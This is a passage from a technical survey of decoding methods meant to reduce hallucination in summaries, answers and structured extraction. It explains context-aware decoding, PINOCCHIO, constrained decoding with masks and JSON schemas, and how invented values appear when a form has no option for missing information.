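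On the full XSum test set, the change raised BART's AlignScore to 60.78 and barely changed ROUGE-L. For PEGASUS, the gain over beam search was 0.12 points. Chae and colleagues call the improvements modest. They checked 500 of their summaries, reading by hand only those with low AlignScores, and still found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords had missed the topic. For an article about a football club's search for a striker, the keywords were fragments of names, so the score did not penalise the unsupported word "January" before "transfer window".

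### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, apply the same idea to general language models, with no second model and no entropy threshold. As in visual contrastive decoding, the model runs twice at every step, but here the second run leaves out the document *c* and keeps only the instruction *q*:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, q, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

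In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how much the document raised it:

$$\tilde p(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid c, q, y_{<t})\left(\frac{p(y_t \mid c, q, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, "Scott" gets 0.30 × √1.2 = 0.33 and "the player" gets 0.12 × √6 = 0.29, so the guessed name still scores slightly higher. With α = 1, the scores are 0.36 and 0.72, so "the player" ranks first.

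The two methods are closely related. Dividing the context-aware score by 1 + α doesn't change which token comes first, and it turns the formula into the mutual-information score with

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

So α = 1 corresponds to the λ of 0.5 in the table above, and α = 0.5 to a λ of 0.33. A λ of 0.33 is five times the tuned weight for BART, and context-aware decoding applies its weight at every token, which helps to explain why its effects are so much larger.

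Shi and colleagues tested eight models, with α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions. In the table, FactKB is an automatic score of factual consistency. NQ is a set of questions, each with a document that contains the answer. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in each document with a random name, so a faithful model should give the replacement.

| Model | FactKB, CNN/DailyMail | FactKB, XSum | Correct, NQ | Correct, NQ-Swap |
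|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 29.4% → 35.5% | 14.7% → 29.0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

The gains are largest where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. FLAN-T5, the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, gains least and loses three points on the unaltered questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to NQ being in its training data. Nearly all current assistants are trained to follow instructions, so FLAN-T5's results are probably the best guide to what users can expect now.

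Another weakness of the summarization figures is that some of the improvement may come from less random sampling, a problem the earlier section on sampling described for vision-language models. The baseline was sampling with a top-p of 0.9. If the model without the document gives every token the same probability, the subtraction has no effect and the method only multiplies the logits by 1 + α. At α = 0.5, that has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.67. The question-answering results don't have this problem because their baseline was greedy decoding.

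### When the contrast overrides a supported answer

Context-aware decoding favours words that the document made more likely, but the document may not support those words. For example, a correct, supported answer might have a probability of 0.60 both with and without the document, because the model already knew it. A wrong answer might rise from 0.02 to 0.20 because the document mentions something related. With α = 0.5, the correct answer's score stays at 0.60, while the wrong answer's score becomes 0.20 × √10 ≈ 0.63.

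Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, report a case in which context-aware decoding, a method intended to prevent hallucinations, produced one. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage names Michael Gambon. Llama and similar models can answer this from memory, and ordinary decoding with the passage also gave the right name. Context-aware decoding and two adaptive versions of it all gave Richard Harris, whom the quoted part of the passage does not mention.

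Their remedy is a gate that chooses between three ways of decoding at every token:

1. If the predictions with and without the passage are nearly the same, and the model without it clearly prefers one token, use the prediction without the passage.
2. Otherwise, if the model with the passage clearly prefers one token, use ordinary decoding with the passage.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method.

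The gate rarely used the third option, so ordinary decoding with the source was good enough for most tokens. The contrast was needed only for the few where the model was uncertain.

The first option suits tasks where the answer only needs to be true, but it is riskier when the output has to stick to a document. In another example, a passage about relations between the United States and China mentions an announcement in 1978 but not the date on which relations were normalised. The gate preserves the model's remembered answer, January 1, 1979, which is factual but counts as a hallucination under the definition used here. For a summary or a document-based answer, dropping the first option and keeping the other two would be safer.

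### Copying, and newer versions of the contrast

Favouring the document more strongly can also produce more copying from it. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, measured faithfulness and copying on FaithDial, the set of conversations that come with a snippet of knowledge. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of replies that an automatic judge found faithful. The second is a score for using the knowledge without repeating long stretches of it, where higher means less copying.

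| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.9 / 30.0 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 91.9 / 39.3 |
| Top-k sampling | 75.3 / 34.5 | 91.5 / 35.1 | 91.6 / 43.8 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4 / 21.7 | 93.3 / 23.8 | 91.9 / 36.5 |
| CoDe | 90.8 / 29.9 | 94.0 / 33.8 | 92.6 / 39.6 |

On Llama 2, context-aware decoding beat greedy decoding by 3.5 points in faithfulness but copied much more. Beam search was almost as faithful, at 89.3 per cent of replies, and copied less (25.6). On Qwen2.5 14B, context-aware decoding had no advantage in faithfulness.

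CoDe, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, adds the two sets of logits instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$\alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid k, x, y_{<t}) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula *k* is the supplied knowledge and *x* the conversation. The weight α rises when the predictions with and without the knowledge diverge, or when the prediction with it is more confident. This mixture makes replies more natural, but it also brings in information the model learned in training. A second step therefore reranks the most likely tokens, favouring those that resemble words in the knowledge or attend strongly to it. Without that step, faithfulness on Llama 2 fell to 85.5 per cent, below greedy decoding, so the gain in faithfulness comes from the reranking.

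Five people also compared replies to 200 FaithDial prompts. They preferred CoDe to context-aware decoding for creativity 5.5 times as often as the reverse, and found it more faithful than every alternative they saw. On the newer models, though, CoDe's automatic faithfulness score was only 0.7 to 2.4 points higher than greedy decoding's.

A different extension gives the model the most important sentences separately. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, combine three predictions at each step, based on the full document *X*, a selection of key sentences *S*, and the prompt *Q* alone:

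$$(1+a_t)\,[\,b_t\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid X,Q) + c_t\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid S,Q)\,] - a_t\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid Q)$$

A small network sets new weights for each token, with *b*ₜ and *c*ₜ summing to one. On CNN/DailyMail, the FactKB score of Llama 2-Chat 7B was 91.3 with ordinary decoding, 93.1 with context-aware decoding and 94.0 with SARA. For the older GPT-Neo, the scores were 70.5, 83.6 and 85.2. But with Mistral on instructional articles, SARA scored 77.1 and context-aware decoding scored 78.0.

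The network learned its weights from a reward that included FactKB, so FactKB is a poor measure of the result. As a separate check, GPT-4 ranked GPT-Neo's summaries and put SARA first for faithfulness in 53 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Most of the gain may be possible without the network, since a contrast with fixed weights that used only the key sentences already reached 84.8 on GPT-Neo.

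Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary context-aware decoding is sensitive to its weight, α. GPT-Neo's FactKB score rose from 70.5 at α = 0 to 83.6 at 0.5, then fell to 73.9 at 1. A value near 0.5 is therefore a reasonable first choice for summaries, as Shi and colleagues also found.

Work in 2026 has varied what the contrast hides, or has dropped the subtraction:

- *From Awareness to Adherence* (2026), on spoken dialogue, hides only the key part of the conversation for the second prediction. The subtraction then isolates the effect of that part.
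- *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes DeCoRe, which compares the full model with a partly masked copy of itself and uses entropy to guide the contrast.
- *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus to the logits of tokens that the context supports, a technique borrowed from text watermarking. It reports better faithfulness scores with little extra computation.
- *SFAD* (2026) builds on speculative decoding, in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them.

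### How PINOCCHIO blocks tokens

All the methods so far change scores, so an unsupported word can still be chosen if its probability is high enough. PINOCCHIO, by King and colleagues, forbids suspect tokens instead. It is a version of beam search that keeps a set of rejected paths. With a beam width of *k*, it works as follows.

1. Extend every partial text by every token, leaving out any path in the rejected set.
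2. Take the 2*k* most probable extensions and test the last token of each. Add those that fail to the rejected set.
3. If any extensions pass, keep the best *k* and continue.
4. If none pass, backtrack: reject the current partial texts, remove the last token from each and search again from there.
5. Return the best finished text, or nothing at all if the search has already backtracked as often as the limit allows.

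A token passes the test in step 2 if it passes any one of eight checks. Several checks use the model's attention to find the five places in the source that matter most at that step, each with a window of about ten tokens.

| Sign | A token passes if |
|---|---|
| Confidence | it is one of the two most probable tokens and the entropy is below a limit |
| Confidence | enough of the ten most probable tokens match the five windows |
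| Attention | the window with the most attention contains it |
| Attention | at least three of the five windows contain it |
| Attention | the windows that contain it hold over a third of the five windows' attention |
| Attention | its embedding is similar to that of a word in the windows, and it is neither capitalised nor a number |
| Word frequency | it is a very common word such as "the" |
| Word frequency | RoBERTa, a general language model, has it among its top five predictions |

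The last two checks assume that predictable words are seldom hallucinations. Finally, PINOCCHIO discards finished texts that needed several backtracks and have high average entropy. It also removes individual high-entropy sentences from longer texts.

A word needs to pass only one check, so the test is more lenient than it looks. The entropy limit for XSum was 1.0. In the Harwick example, "outdoor" was the second most probable word and the entropy was 0.94, so it would pass the first check and stay in the summary. With the limit of 0.75 that King and colleagues used for scientific texts, it would have to pass another check.

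PINOCCHIO replaces unsupported first names with "Mr" or "Ms". It needs this special rule because BART, after training on XSum, could hardly write a surname without a first name, so blocking one wrong first name only led to another. Choosing between the titles still means guessing the person's gender, and King and colleagues recommend a neutral title for real use.

Annotators rated the results from 1 to 5, where 5 means fully supported. The second dataset contains short descriptions of scientific concepts, based on research papers.

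| | XSum: BART | XSum: PINOCCHIO | Science: BART | Science: PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 282 | 211 | 268 | 207 |
| Fully faithful | 28.7% | 42.2% | 20.9% | 39.6% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 70.9% | 82.0% | 55.2% | 76.8% |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

PINOCCHIO raised the share of fully faithful outputs by about half on XSum and nearly doubled it on the scientific descriptions, with a small loss of fluency. These are the strongest human ratings for any method in this section, but PINOCCHIO produced no output for a quarter of the inputs.

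### Scoring a system that can abstain

A fair comparison has to count PINOCCHIO's empty outputs. King and colleagues use F1, which combines precision (the faithful share of the outputs) with recall (the share of all inputs that got a faithful output). On XSum, the percentages correspond to these counts:

| | BART | PINOCCHIO |
|---|---|---|
| Fully faithful | 81 | 89 |
| Flawed | 201 | 122 |
| No output | 0 | 71 |
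| Precision | 81/282 = 0.287 | 89/211 = 0.422 |
| Recall | 81/282 = 0.287 | 89/282 = 0.316 |

PINOCCHIO's F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.422 \times 0.316}{0.422 + 0.316} = \frac{2\times 89}{211+282} = 0.361$$

against 0.287 for BART. The counts are more informative than the score. PINOCCHIO produced only eight more faithful summaries than BART, a difference that could be due to chance. It produced 79 fewer flawed ones, largely because it declined to write 71. It chose the omissions fairly well: BART's own summaries of those articles scored 0.44 points below its average for faithfulness.

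On the scientific descriptions, abstention explains less. The number of fully faithful outputs rose from 56 to 82, and F1 from 0.209 to 0.345.

The result on XSum also depends on how strictly the summaries are judged. If a rating of 4, which allows minor unsupported details, counts as acceptable, BART has 200 acceptable summaries and PINOCCHIO has 173, and F1 falls slightly, from 0.709 to 0.702. On the scientific descriptions, F1 still rises under this looser standard, from 0.55 to 0.67.

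F1 treats an empty output and a flawed one as equally bad for recall, and many users would not. A simple alternative gives one point for each faithful output and subtracts a cost *c* for each flawed one, with zero for an empty output:

$$V = \text{faithful} - c \times \text{flawed}$$

On XSum this gives 81 − 201*c* for BART and 89 − 122*c* for PINOCCHIO, so PINOCCHIO is better for any *c* above zero. But BART is worth using only if *c* is below 0.40, and PINOCCHIO only if it is below 0.73, because above those values their totals are negative. Someone who thinks a flawed summary does as much harm as a faithful one does good (*c* = 1) would be better off with neither. Choosing *c* before the test prevents the developer from picking whichever score favours the new method.

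### What the checks miss

The checks apply to single words, but many errors lie in how words relate to one another. "The council voted to repair the pool" contradicts the Harwick item, yet all of its words occur there once "repairs" is reduced to its base form. King and colleagues examined 20 flawed descriptions that PINOCCHIO had let through. About a fifth contained wrong paraphrases or omissions that changed the meaning, and another fifth confused two entities.

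The checks can also block faithful wording. In "Harwick is to lose its swimming pool", the word "lose" has no match in the source, so it can pass only on the basis of confidence, similarity or RoBERTa's predictions. About half of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the article, but in a small sample annotators judged only 18 per cent to be unsupported. A stricter test would block more hallucinations but also more paraphrases. On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries mostly follow the source's wording, PINOCCHIO rarely intervened and withheld only 47 of 10,990 summaries.

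The settings also do not transfer easily between datasets or models. King and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at about 20 examples from each dataset, and they switched off the common-word check for XSum and the similarity check for the scientific texts. In preliminary tests, settings that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS.

PINOCCHIO did worse in a later rerun by Chae and colleagues, where it lowered BART's AlignScore on XSum from 60.0 to 57.8 and ROUGE-L from 35.9 to 28.0. In the original experiment, ROUGE-L fell only from 34.9 to 33.8 on the same articles. The rerun withheld 6 per cent of the summaries, compared with 26 per cent in the original, so it was not the same system in practice. Human ratings deserve more weight than AlignScore, but a method whose results change this much between implementations needs to be tested again wherever someone adopts it.

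### Access and cost

Some of these methods need the model's internal states as well as its token probabilities.

| Method | Extra computation | Access beyond token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty penalty | four more models of the same size | none |
| Mutual information | a small language model | none |
| Context-aware decoding | a second run of the model at each step | none |
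| SARA | two more runs, and a small trained network | the model's last layer |
| CoDe | a second run | hidden states and attention |
| PINOCCHIO | RoBERTa, and repeated steps after backtracking | attention and embeddings |

The small language model can be very small. Chae and colleagues used one with 45 million parameters beside BART's 406 million.

Most commercial interfaces do not support these methods. Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 only with ordinary decoding, because the interface did not expose the logits these methods need. Both models sometimes dropped a correct answer when given a misleading passage, so these newer models still have the problem.

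For anyone running an open-weight model, context-aware decoding is the easiest of these methods to try, since it needs no training and has one setting. A fair test would compare outputs with and without it, using α = 0.5 for the method and greedy decoding in both cases, and would measure copying as well as faithfulness. It should also list the answers that went from supported to unsupported, since an average can hide errors like the one about Dumbledore.

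## Restricting output to a schema, a list or the source's own words

The methods in the previous section estimate which words the source does not support. With a hard constraint, the decoder instead enforces a rule written in advance at every step, for example that every name must come from a list or that every quotation must occur in the source. The effect on hallucination depends on how well the rule matches what the source supports, and a badly written rule can force the model to produce an unsupported answer.

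### Masking and rescaling

At each step the decoder works out the set *A*ₜ of tokens that can still lead to a permitted text. It gives every other token a probability of zero (the mask) and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum *Z*ₜ:

$$p_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbb{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the Harwick example, a ban on "outdoor" leaves "town" (0.5) and "main" (0.1), so *Z*ₜ is 0.6, and dividing by it raises the two probabilities to 0.83 and 0.17. Setting the forbidden logits to minus infinity before softmax both removes the forbidden tokens and rescales the rest. Rescaling matters for sampling but not for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable remaining token either way.

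### What each kind of constraint guarantees

The oldest constraints concern individual words. Grid beam search forces chosen words or phrases to appear in the output. It keeps a separate beam for each number of required tokens already written, and returns only a finished text from the beam that contains them all. Constrained Abstractive Summarization applies the same idea to summaries, with required phrases such as names from the source. This protects against omissions, but a summary that must contain "close" and "pool" can still read "The council voted to close the outdoor pool" even if the source doesn't support it.

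A list of permitted words can directly limit what a model adds to its source. Hartman, Bapat and colleagues (2023), in *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients*, built such a list for each clinical note. They found which terms from a medical dictionary occur in the note, added synonyms, and banned every other term in the dictionary. In one case, BART's summary of an admission note included "altered mental status and hypotension", neither of which the note mentioned. With the ban, the summary instead listed the patient's mitral regurgitation and diabetes, which were both in the note.

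The average effect was smaller. The share of words that the DAE classifier flagged as unsupported fell from 9.9 to 7.2 per cent on daily notes and from 6.3 to 5.7 per cent on admission histories. ROUGE barely changed. DAE may not be reliable on this material, since it also flagged 31 per cent of the words in daily summaries by TextRank, a baseline that copies text from the notes. The system still invented surgeons' names and mixed up dates, because the dictionary covered only medical terms. Like PINOCCHIO's checks, the ban also misses errors in how words relate. For example, if a note contains "no history of diabetes", the system may still write that the patient has diabetes.

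To restrict output to a closed list, the decoder stores the entries in a prefix tree, where entries that begin with the same tokens share a branch. Suppose the list of Harwick councillors is Mary Hale, Mary Hart and Paul Zimmer. The first token must be "Mary" or "Paul". After "Mary", the decoder allows only "Hale" or "Hart", and it lets the text end only after a complete name.

The same structure can hold every passage of a source, so that each quotation is word for word. It can also hold paths through a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between entities), so that a chain of reasoning uses only links in the graph.

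A grammar describes a whole format. The most common case is a JSON schema, which specifies the named fields of a data record, the type of each value and, for some fields, a list of permitted values. Software compiles the schema into a machine that tracks the position in the format and determines which tokens may follow. The delay this adds depends on the software. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4 per cent. Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile one and usually slowed generation by 9 to 13 per cent.

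| Constraint | Guaranteed in a finished text | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | every required word occurs | invented details around them |
| Permitted terms | no dictionary term that is missing from the source | wrong relations between terms; invented words outside the dictionary |
| Closed list | the answer is an entry on the list | the wrong entry |
| Quotations | the words occur together in the source | a misleading extract |
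| Knowledge-graph paths | every link exists in the graph | an irrelevant path, or an error in the graph |
| JSON schema | the right fields, types and permitted values | any false value of the right type |

Requiring the model to quote the source exactly comes closest to guaranteeing faithfulness, but an exact quotation can still mislead. If the source reads "The mayor denied that the pool was unsafe", the constraint allows the model to output "the pool was unsafe".

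### Why a mask cannot make the right answer less likely

Masking has a reputation for making models less accurate. In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published a short proof that it cannot do so under certain conditions. Take a right answer *y*\* that satisfies the constraint, and hold fixed the prompt *x* and any reasoning *r* that the model has already written. Multiplying the masked probabilities along *y*\* gives

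$$p_C(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

The next token of *y*\* is always in the allowed set, so the mask never removes it. Each *Z* is a sum of probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability of *y*\*. If the mask removes any token with a positive probability at any step, the right answer becomes strictly more likely.

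Similarly, the mask does not change the output of greedy decoding if the unmasked model would have produced a permitted answer, because every token in that answer was already the most probable one. Beam search lacks this property, because the mask frees places in the beam for a partial text that may later overtake the right one.

The proof covers only the right answer, but a mask can also make wrong answers more likely. Suppose a model returns the right value with probability 0.5, a wrong value with probability 0.2 and malformed output with probability 0.3. A mask that removes the malformed output raises the probability of the right value to 0.71 and of a wrong value to 0.29. Software can detect malformed output, but a wrong value in a valid record looks like any other value. The mask therefore produces more correct records but also more undetected errors.

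### Tests on eleven open models

Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on joining the last letters of several names. They distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces only the JSON structure. A validity constraint adds something known about the answer, for example that it has exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint prescribes part of the reasoning, such as an opening "Let's think step by step".

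The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on the four-name puzzle. The models either reasoned inside a JSON field or reasoned freely and then answered in JSON.

| Model and place of reasoning | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, inside JSON | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, free | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, inside JSON | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
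| Gemma 2 9B, free | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, inside JSON | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, free | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

No mask lowered the score in any row. The format constraint helped where a model failed to write acceptable JSON. Part of that gain comes from strict marking, since an otherwise good record wrapped in a Markdown code block counted as a failure. The validity constraint fixed answers that did not match the model's reasoning. In one case, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and requiring four letters changed the answer to "oyaa".

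Reasoning constraints gave mixed results. The prescribed opening generally helped on mathematics, but it lowered one Qwen model's score on a set of competition problems by 6.6 points. The proof does not cover such constraints, because it takes the reasoning as given.

None of these tasks measures unsupported content. You can tell from the question alone that an answer must have four letters, but few rules of that kind distinguish a supported name from an invented one.

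### How far the proof answers the reports of harm

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), the best-known warning about fixed formats, found that strict formats could hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning but help with classification. On a medical diagnosis dataset, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode.

The proof is only a partial answer to this, because a request for JSON changes the prompt and where the model reasons, as well as the decoder. In the Llama rows above, with both constraints in force, the model got 2 per cent right when it reasoned inside JSON and 71 per cent when it reasoned freely first. The mask on the final answer does not cause this loss. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that the instruction to use a format lowers scores by 3.9 points on average and that enforcing the format lowers them by another 1.6.

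Another objection, raised in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), is that masking distorts the probabilities of the texts that remain. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1, and the model assigns every string the same probability. The permitted strings should therefore have a probability of 1/17 each. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so half of all outputs begin with 0, and the only permitted string that begins with 0 is 00000. That string gets a probability of 1/2, and the other sixteen get 1/32 each.

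This is compatible with the proof. If the right answer is 10110, its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask. All of the probability freed by the mask goes to a single wrong answer.

The same thing can happen with a list of names. Suppose the source supports the answer "Mary Hale", but the model's most probable answer is "Paul Reed", which is not on the Harwick list. The model gives "Paul" a probability of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.3. After "Paul", it gives "Zimmer" only 0.01. After "Mary", it gives "Hale" 0.8 and "Hart" 0.1.

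| Name | Probability without the mask | Probability with masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Zimmer | 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.67 |
| Mary Hale | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Mary Hart | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.04 |

The right name is now slightly more likely, but the most likely output is a name to which the model originally gave almost no probability. Greedy decoding also returns "Paul Zimmer", because it chooses "Paul" before the list rules out "Reed". Beam search with a width of 2 would find "Mary Hale" if it ranks the candidates by their original probabilities. If it uses the rescaled ones, "Paul Zimmer" ranks first again, because the forced step from "Paul" to "Zimmer" has a probability of 1 and doesn't lower its score.

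Sampling complete texts until one satisfies the constraint avoids the distortion, but it may take many attempts. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* proposes a sampling method that gradually approaches the undistorted probabilities. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, SHIM, to estimate how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid text, and multiply the token's probability by that estimate. In their tests, SHIM reduced the distortion to between a fifth and a quarter of the level under plain masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while the earlier sampling method took up to 20 times as long.

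*GrammarRL* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model for the grammar, which raised the scores of constrained greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average across three tasks. These methods bring the output closer to what is probable under the model, which improves faithfulness only if the model assigns higher probability to supported answers.

### When the true answer is not on the form

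The proof holds only if the right answer satisfies the constraint. In document extraction, the right answer often doesn't, because the document may not contain the requested information.

Suppose a form has a required field for the first name of the Harwick council leader, which the news item does not give. The model puts 0.90 on "not stated", 0.06 on "John" and 0.04 on "James", but the form accepts only names. The mask removes "not stated", and the remaining probabilities are divided by 0.10:

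| Answer | Without the mask | Names only | Names or null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated (null) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| John | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| James | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The chance of an invented name has risen from 10 to 100 per cent. Nothing in the record shows a problem, and the rescaled probability of "John" is fairly high. If the schema also accepts null, the standard JSON value for missing data, the probabilities return to their original values.

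*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this situation with thirteen models. In the main test, each model read a social-media post and saw that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not what any reply said, and had to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a form that required a concrete value in every field. The table shows the percentage of answers with an invented reaction.

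| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 behaves as the worked example predicts, and adding an option not to answer eliminates the problem. In this test the form was only part of the prompt, so a model could still refuse to fill it in. Haiku refused every time and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials, which explains their low rates in the last column.

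The type of field also affects whether a model invents an answer. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because that field accepted only a fixed set of values. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available".

Usman also tested five small open models, using a mask to enforce the form. Even when the mask permitted "insufficient evidence" or null, none of the models used that option in 40 trials each on fields they could otherwise fill only by inventing something. These models had also invented reactions in 82 to 100 per cent of their prose answers, so they presumably gave "insufficient evidence" little probability even without the mask. Permitting null lets a model abstain if it already tends to, but cannot give it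 that tendency. The inputs were artificial and came from only two areas of use, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary documents, where most of the requested information is present.

### When "None" is on the list but the model words it differently

A constraint can also exclude a right answer because of its wording. Lee tested three Qwen3 models on choosing a software tool for a user's request, or "None" if no tool fit. The permitted answers were ten tool names and "None". Each model was tested on 200 requests with a suitable tool and the same 200 without one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from free generation to the restricted list.

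| Model and language | Requests where "None" is right | Requests where a tool is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The restricted list made the models better at choosing a tool but often worse at declining to use one. This is consistent with the proof, even though "None" was always a permitted answer. Lee used greedy decoding, and a mask cannot change a greedy answer that already consists of permitted tokens. Apart from ties, the correct refusals that were lost must therefore have been worded differently, perhaps with an explanation before "None". Lee's scoring accepted those wordings but the list excluded them, so the mask forced the model to give a listed answer instead, and it did not always give "None".

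In a third condition, Lee let the models write freely but stopped them at the end of the first line, as the restricted list does implicitly. The results show how easily one can misread a comparison without this condition. For the smallest model in Korean, the early stop lowered the score by 20.0 points on requests where "None" was right, and the list then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only unrestricted output with the list would have shown almost no effect. For the 4B model in English, the early stop alone accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained on tool choice.

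Nguyen and colleagues found a similar drawback in a small experiment on film reviews. They asked four models for the label "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points in all four models, even though a suitable word was always available.

### Valid records with wrong values

In data extraction, a model's output can fit a schema and still contain many wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each value with a checked answer. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, the median model produced valid JSON that fitted the schema 97.5 per cent of the time, but even the best model, GLM-4.7, got only 83.0 per cent of the values exactly right. Any model's highest score was 67.2 per cent on text from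 scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meeting transcripts.

Some of the errors are hallucinations. In one record, a model returned "25 to 35" for a product's target age when the source gave 15 to 35 years. Others are only differences in wording or order, because scoring requires an exact match. "United States" counts as an error where the answer is "American", as does a correct list in a different order. The error rate of 17 per cent on Wikipedia passages is therefore an upper limit on hallucination among these values. The researchers work for a company whose own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranked sixth overall, but the finding about valid but wrong records does not depend on its rank.

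The main test included the schema in the prompt but did not enforce it. The researchers repeated the test with three models on 115 meeting transcripts and had the providers enforce the schema. Invalid records score zero, so dividing the value accuracy by the share of valid records gives a rough accuracy for the valid records.

| Model | Values correct | Records valid | Values correct in valid records |
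|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 86.0% → 95.6% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% → 21.2% | 77.3% → 86.9% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 86.9% → 80.8% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcing the schema changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows almost no change. The two Gemini models gained because they produced more valid records, and the values in those records are no more reliable than before.

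The GPT-5.4 row also shows that a provider's enforcement does not always increase the number of valid records. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 PDF documents, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 51 per cent of the outputs were valid. With the providers' enforced modes, only 37 per cent were, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. All three providers rejected the CV schema, although the models had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt. No model produced a valid record for the 369-field schema with either method.

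Enforcing the schema lowered GPT-5's score on credit agreements from 86.9 to 70.0 per cent. It raised the model's score on research papers from zero to 32.3 per cent, because without enforcement the model had returned no valid output for them. Masking invalid tokens guarantees a valid record only if the software accepts the schema and the model finishes the record before the length limit.

Chavan's experiment with small models shows which errors a mask can correct. Five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters attempted 14 tasks, such as extracting the items on a receipt. Without a mask, 79 to 100 per cent of their outputs fitted the schema, and with one, all of them did. Two models had written prices as text instead of numbers, which the mask corrected in every case. But when a task required a web search and then an email, the smallest model left out the email with or without the mask, because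 the schema accepted a single action. Another model included an email under the mask, but its text read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan wrote the few tasks by hand, so these cases are better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

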